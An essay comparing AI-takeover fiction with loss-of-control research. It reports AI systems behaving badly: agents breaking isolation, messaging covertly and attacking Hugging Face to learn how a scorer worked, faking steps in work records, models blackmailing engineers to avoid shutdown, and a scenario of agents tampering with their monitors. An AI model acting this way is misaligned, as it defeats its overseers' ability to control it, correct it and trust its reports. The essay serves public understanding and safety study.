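The last interviews took place in February 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the students who placed a takeover 100 to 200 years away had not seen news of that kind. They might now expect trouble sooner, or they might think less about Skynet and more about the real systems in the news, as students did once they had used ChatGPT.

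That autumn, Qubit's *Az AI-katasztrófáról kész történeteink vannak, de a pozitív jövőt nehezen tudjuk elképzelni* ("We have ready-made stories about an AI catastrophe, but struggle to imagine a positive future") described the same 60 interviews as "our research", so Vicsek, Pinter or both must have contributed to it. The article discusses the warnings about human extinction that had become prominent in the media, and points out that a company can advertise the power of its technology by calling it a danger to civilisation, and that strict regulation may keep out smaller competitors. Other companies gain by playing the danger down. These are good reasons to ask who benefits from a prediction, but they don't show whether it is true.

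The article doesn't dismiss warnings about AI for sounding like films, and accepts that *The Terminator* and similar stories can help people recognise dangers such as losing control of AI. It argues that the real problem is a lack of detailed alternatives that take society into account. People who can imagine only the present course or a catastrophe may conclude that they must either accept the future technology companies offer or try to prevent the disaster. To widen the choice, the article recommends including workers, teachers, artists and marginalised groups in backcasting, because otherwise the "positive future" could easily become the one the technology elite wants.

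## How the stories compare with what researchers mean by loss of control

Most of the Budapest students found some truth in films about AI. Some parts of takeover stories are closer to current research than others.

| Story | The machine's goal | Why it acts against people | Does it break its instructions? | How fast it wins | How people stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | To serve people and guard them from harm | Free people take risks | It stops obeying but keeps guarding | Step by step, through free trials and contracts | They try and fail |
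| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | To run the economy for humanity's good | Opponents might destroy the Machines | No, if Calvin is right | Gradually, and hardly anyone notices | They can't, because the Machines allow for disobedience |
| *Colossus* (1970) | To prevent war | Governments try to regain control | It disobeys orders but keeps its purpose | Soon after its launch | They try and fail |
| *Casshan* (1973) | To repair the environment | People pollute, or lightning has damaged him | Unclear | Town by town | A ray destroys his army, and Casshan kills him |
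| *The Terminator* (1984) and its first sequel | To run America's defences | Its operators try to switch it off | Yes | It starts a nuclear war 25 days after going online | A human resistance defeats it after a long war |
| *I, Robot* (2004) | To keep people safe | Free people endanger themselves | Disputed | In one night | Spooner destroys the central computer |

Someone who knew AI only from such stories might think that a dangerous machine must hate people or be conscious, that a takeover looks like a war, and that a hero can turn the machine off. Asimov's laws also popularized the idea that good intentions or fixed rules are enough to keep a machine safe, although several of these stories contradict that idea.

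### Hatred and consciousness

Skynet turns on people once it becomes self-aware, and BK-1 does so after lightning brings him to life. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers on superhuman AI, found that nearly all serious accounts of the risk reject the idea of machines that spontaneously turn hostile. The danger they describe is indifference, where a machine pursues a goal that leaves people out and they suffer as a result.

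A machine that is indifferent to people could still act against them. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, describe an argument known as instrumental convergence. Whatever a machine is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it has more resources, stays switched on and stops people from interfering. Suppose a company tells an AI system to keep its warehouses full. The system can't do that if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this, even if it feels no fear or anger. Skynet's resistance to its operators fits this argument, but the argument doesn't require a machine to become self-aware.

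Researchers use "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, which it could have without feeling anything. Uuk and colleagues judged the evidence that models have it "weakly implausible", because the best study counted against it and the others couldn't distinguish self-knowledge from memorised facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nevertheless warns that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently as a result. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model could recognise a test from its wording and still know little about itself.

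The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real case against which to check these ideas about motive. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software weaknesses, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, found a way to exchange messages and worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

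Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, sent staff to OpenAI to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

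The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR's main findings do not include any hatred of people or wish to rule them. Self-preservation also explains little of their behaviour, since some agents joined experiments to help the group learn, even though this could make them fail their own tasks. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected to find agents stealing answers.

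This account of the motive is an interpretation. The investigators relied partly on the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked, which may not fully explain the agents' actions. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

### A war with robots

A war with robots gives film-makers action to show. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than a human victory over robot warriors, but that it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

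People could also lose control too slowly for anybody to notice a turning point. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without hostile machines or any single breakthrough, because present trends and incentives would be enough to gradually reduce people's influence over the systems that run society. A company might sensibly replace its managers with AI, and a ministry might sensibly replace its officials. After enough such decisions, the economy and the state might no longer depend on people or have much reason to serve them.

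"With Folded Hands" is much closer to gradual disempowerment than *The Terminator* is. People let the humanoids into their homes and courts because the machines are useful. But the humanoids all follow one directive and take orders from one computer, whereas gradual disempowerment can happen without a plan. A reader of Williamson might therefore look for a single machine in charge and miss the thousands of separate decisions by which people give up control.

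*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual account for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption may be wrong, because a society whose institutions were failing might also lose the ability to build better AI.

Cotra describes a scenario with both slow and sudden stages. Agents first hide inside an AI company and tamper with the systems meant to detect them. Newer models join them, the company hands over more of its work, and governments come to depend on the results. People have lost most of their control by the time the agents seize power by force. In August 2026, Cotra thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. That is one investigator's personal forecast, and the later steps are more speculative.

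### The off switch

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits loss of control to cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Colossus's takeover would meet that definition, but VIKI's might not, because Spooner can end it by destroying one computer, which he can reach and knows he has to destroy.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency planning on whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". If it is extremely costly, people can still choose to do it, for example by shutting down networks that hospitals and banks rely on. If it is impossible, they have to live with the result indefinitely. The paper points out that people might survive this but no longer matter. The citizens in "With Folded Hands" are in that position.

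Researchers have seen models try to avoid being switched off, at least in artificial tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier study by their company, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The study placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tracking resistance to shutdown and the ability to self-copy as early signs of danger. Destroying one computer would do little to stop a system that had copied itself to many others.

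The evidence for self-preservation and self-copying is still weak. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies, asking whether each measured what it was supposed to, covered the whole ability, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which doesn't mean that the danger is unlikely. They found only two studies of self-copying, with conflicting results. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, and none provided strong evidence about behaviour in the real world.

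People also have to know that something is wrong before they can use an off switch. In films they usually do, because the machine reveals itself, often by attacking with an army. The Hugging Face agents, however, sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, through a channel that OpenAI had neither expected nor allowed.

### Good intentions and fixed rules

Many researchers agree with Williamson about rules. Uuk and colleagues use the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between several kinds of control. Under explicit control, a machine does exactly what people tell it, which is dangerous because people rarely say everything they mean. Under delegated control, it does what it predicts people would approve of, without waiting for orders. Yampolskiy argues that people who delegate everything have lost control. In between, a machine can use common sense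 or try to work out what a person intended. A machine with more freedom to interpret orders will cause fewer accidents by taking them literally, but its behaviour will be harder to predict.

VIKI goes beyond even delegated control because it acts on its own view of what is good for people, although they plainly don't approve. Rewording the First Law would rule out VIKI's reading of it, but the engineers would still have to decide how much interpretation to allow.

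Anthropic's experiments suggest that examples of good behaviour have limits too. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do something unethical in situations very like those in their tests, but the rate of misbehaviour in the tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Conversations in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked about as well, though they used far less text and resembled the tests much less.

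These results come from a company testing its own models in invented situations. If they hold more widely, teaching a model why an action is wrong works better than only showing it what to do. However, VIKI also gives reasons to justify the curfew.

A misspecified goal can also do harm on a small scale. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. When OpenAI used a score to measure how well its agents could exploit software, the agents pursued the score itself. Similarly, the humanoids keep everyone safe and contented, as Sledge asked, but in a way he would not have accepted before his operation.

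A clearer rule might not have stopped the agents. According to METR, they recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. VIKI, by contrast, believes it is obeying the laws correctly. Closing a loophole only helps if the machine is trying to stay within its rules, but a story in which a machine finds a loophole can leave the impression that closing it would solve the problem.

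### What VIKI gets right and wrong

The machines in stories of protective takeover do harm while pursuing a purpose that people gave them, without an unexplained change of heart. In this important respect, the stories are closer to research than *The Terminator* is. They also show why people might hand over power willingly. The Singapore Consensus includes deliberate human decisions to release highly independent AI systems among the ways people could lose control, and Calvin's speech in "The Evitable Conflict" is the kind of argument that could persuade someone to make that decision.

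But VIKI understands its task far better than anyone can assume a real system would. It has three laws in plain English and can explain how it interprets each one. Its makers could at least have spotted the ambiguity in the First Law by rereading it. Developers shape today's models largely through examples and scores, and they can't simply look up the goal a model has learned. That goal may match the intended one during training but differ from it elsewhere, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

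VIKI also explains itself truthfully to the people it is about to overpower. The Hugging Face agents, by contrast, looked for ways to falsify the records of their work. METR found faked steps in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though all the faked steps it saw were small. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer rather than human investigators, but the investigators depend on the same records. People who expect a dangerous machine to explain itself, as VIKI and Colossus do, may get no warning.

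The research also doesn't show that a machine is likely to take power out of concern for humanity. Uuk and colleagues left delegated control and passive loss of control out of their review, so it offers little evidence about a well-meaning guardian. The 700 agents at OpenAI had a much pettier aim, which was to find out how an exam was marked. The events leading up to their break-in would probably bore a film audience.

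### Fiction is not evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute behind the "3 Laws Unsafe" campaign, thinks people shouldn't even use these stories as a starting point for discussing AI. He complained that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, people immediately mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

His main objection is that a storyteller can't say "I don't know". A forecaster can give a 30 per cent chance to one outcome and 20 per cent to another, but a novelist has to choose, and every choice makes the story less likely to come true. If a plot depends on ten independent details, each with an even chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 1 in 1,000, and a film contains far more than ten. Someone who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* is therefore singling out one possibility from an enormous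 number before anyone has found a reason to consider it.

A class of outcomes can be likely even when every particular story about it is unlikely. It is extremely improbable that machines will farm people for electricity while keeping their minds in a simulation of 1999. But people could lose control of AI in many other ways, and the chance that at least one of them happens can be much higher than the chance of any particular one. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to predict the future from a plot, but it doesn't show that the general danger is small, and he doesn't think it is.

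He also believed that films distort people's judgement even when they know the plots are invented. His evidence is his own conversations, in which people would ask whether AI hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if citing a historical case. In Young and Carpenter's experiment, a list of films made no significant difference to most people's views of autonomous weapons, which suggests that the distortion may be weaker than he feared, at least on that subject.

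### Warnings that sound like films

People can make the same mistake in reverse by rejecting a warning because it resembles a film, though appearing in a film makes a scenario neither more nor less likely. Eden found that critics often attacked film plots instead of the arguments researchers had made. Some even attributed those plots to writers who had carefully distanced themselves from them.

Some sceptics who mention films also give a reason for their doubts. An article in The Wire Science calls the risk low, "be they Skynet or Lemony Snicket", because its author sees no obvious path from programs that predict the next word to an AI that forms hostile intent or evades every attempt to contain it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) record a similar objection in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey written to rebut such doubts, and reply that uncertainty about the route is a poor reason to put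 off preparing.

The objection deserves a better answer than that, since nobody can prepare for every danger that has no known route. Part of an answer came later, when the agents at OpenAI got around several barriers meant to isolate them, though not every possible barrier. They had no hostile intent, so the motive expected in the article belongs more to Skynet than to the research.

It is less clear how often the resemblance to films puts people off. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) examined why warnings of extinction had not mobilised the public for long. They point to people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty grasping exponential growth, and the lack of any connection with their own lives. All three would apply to a warning about AI even if nobody had made a film about it.

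### Distraction from present harms

Another complaint is that talk of a takeover draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. The Wire Science article suggests that this suits AI companies, because warning of a hypothetical catastrophe costs them much less than fixing immediate problems. If so, takeover films might also be helping these companies.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments with 10,800 people. According to the University of Zurich, where Gilardi works, participants remained aware of present threats even after the researchers showed them apocalyptic warnings, and they consistently gave priority to problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

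Hoes announced the result by contrasting those problems with "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, called that phrase totally inappropriate but accepted the finding. The post argued that any bias on her part would have favored the opposite result, which makes the finding more convincing.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, that a person who worries about extinction stops worrying about jobs. But they tested warnings, not feature films, and measured only the concerns of individuals. Parliamentary committees have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space, so takeover stories could crowd out other subjects there even if every reader could worry about both. The experiments also don't test the suspicion about companies' motives, since a company might hope to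 distract the public and fail.

Trippenbach and colleagues also provide evidence against large-scale distraction. They report that concern about AI rises when messages deal with nearby harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. If those harms hold people's attention better than extinction does, stories about Skynet are unlikely to distract from them.

### Stories as thought experiments

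Eden disliked the blockbusters but thought some science fiction had greatly improved people's understanding of how AI might behave. He preferred *2001* and *Ex Machina*, whose machines he found subtler and more rational.

A story needs no evidence about the future to show that a rule is badly written. It only has to describe one case, however unlikely, in which somebody follows the rule and the result is terrible. "With Folded Hands" does this for a directive to guard people from harm, and an engineer can check the flaw without believing in Wing IV. Philosophers use invented cases in the same way, as Grau does with the doctor who kills one patient to save five.

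A good thought experiment changes one thing at a time, but films rarely do. *Casshan* combines two possible causes of the war, the android's task and a bolt of lightning, so a viewer can't tell which was responsible. In *I, Robot*, viewers might object to the curfew, the killings or the monopoly. The author also decides the outcome. Asimov's Machines run the economy well because he wrote that they do, so his fiction isn't evidence that real machines would.

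Yudkowsky worried most that borrowed stories stop people from using their own imaginations. The Budapest interviews partly support this, since many students' first image of a bad future came from *The Terminator*. But few of them could describe a good future, and they had hardly any films about one to borrow from, so without these stories people might have less to say and no more original ideas.

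### Stories that train the machines

Takeover stories may also influence AI models, which learn from human writing. Kutasov and colleagues think this partly explains Claude's blackmail. In their view, the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it had learned to expect AIs to behave, "most likely" from science fiction. When they gave a model documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with new stories about AIs that behave well, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the wider idea by training small models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave noticeably worse, while documents about well-behaved AI cut their misbehaviour score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these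 effects but didn't remove them. Neither experiment separated the effect of existing science fiction from that of other writing about AI, so the influence of films and novels remains a reasonable guess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers filtering out "AI doom" material, but warns that this might make the models less capable. A thorough filter would also have to remove much of what safety researchers have written.
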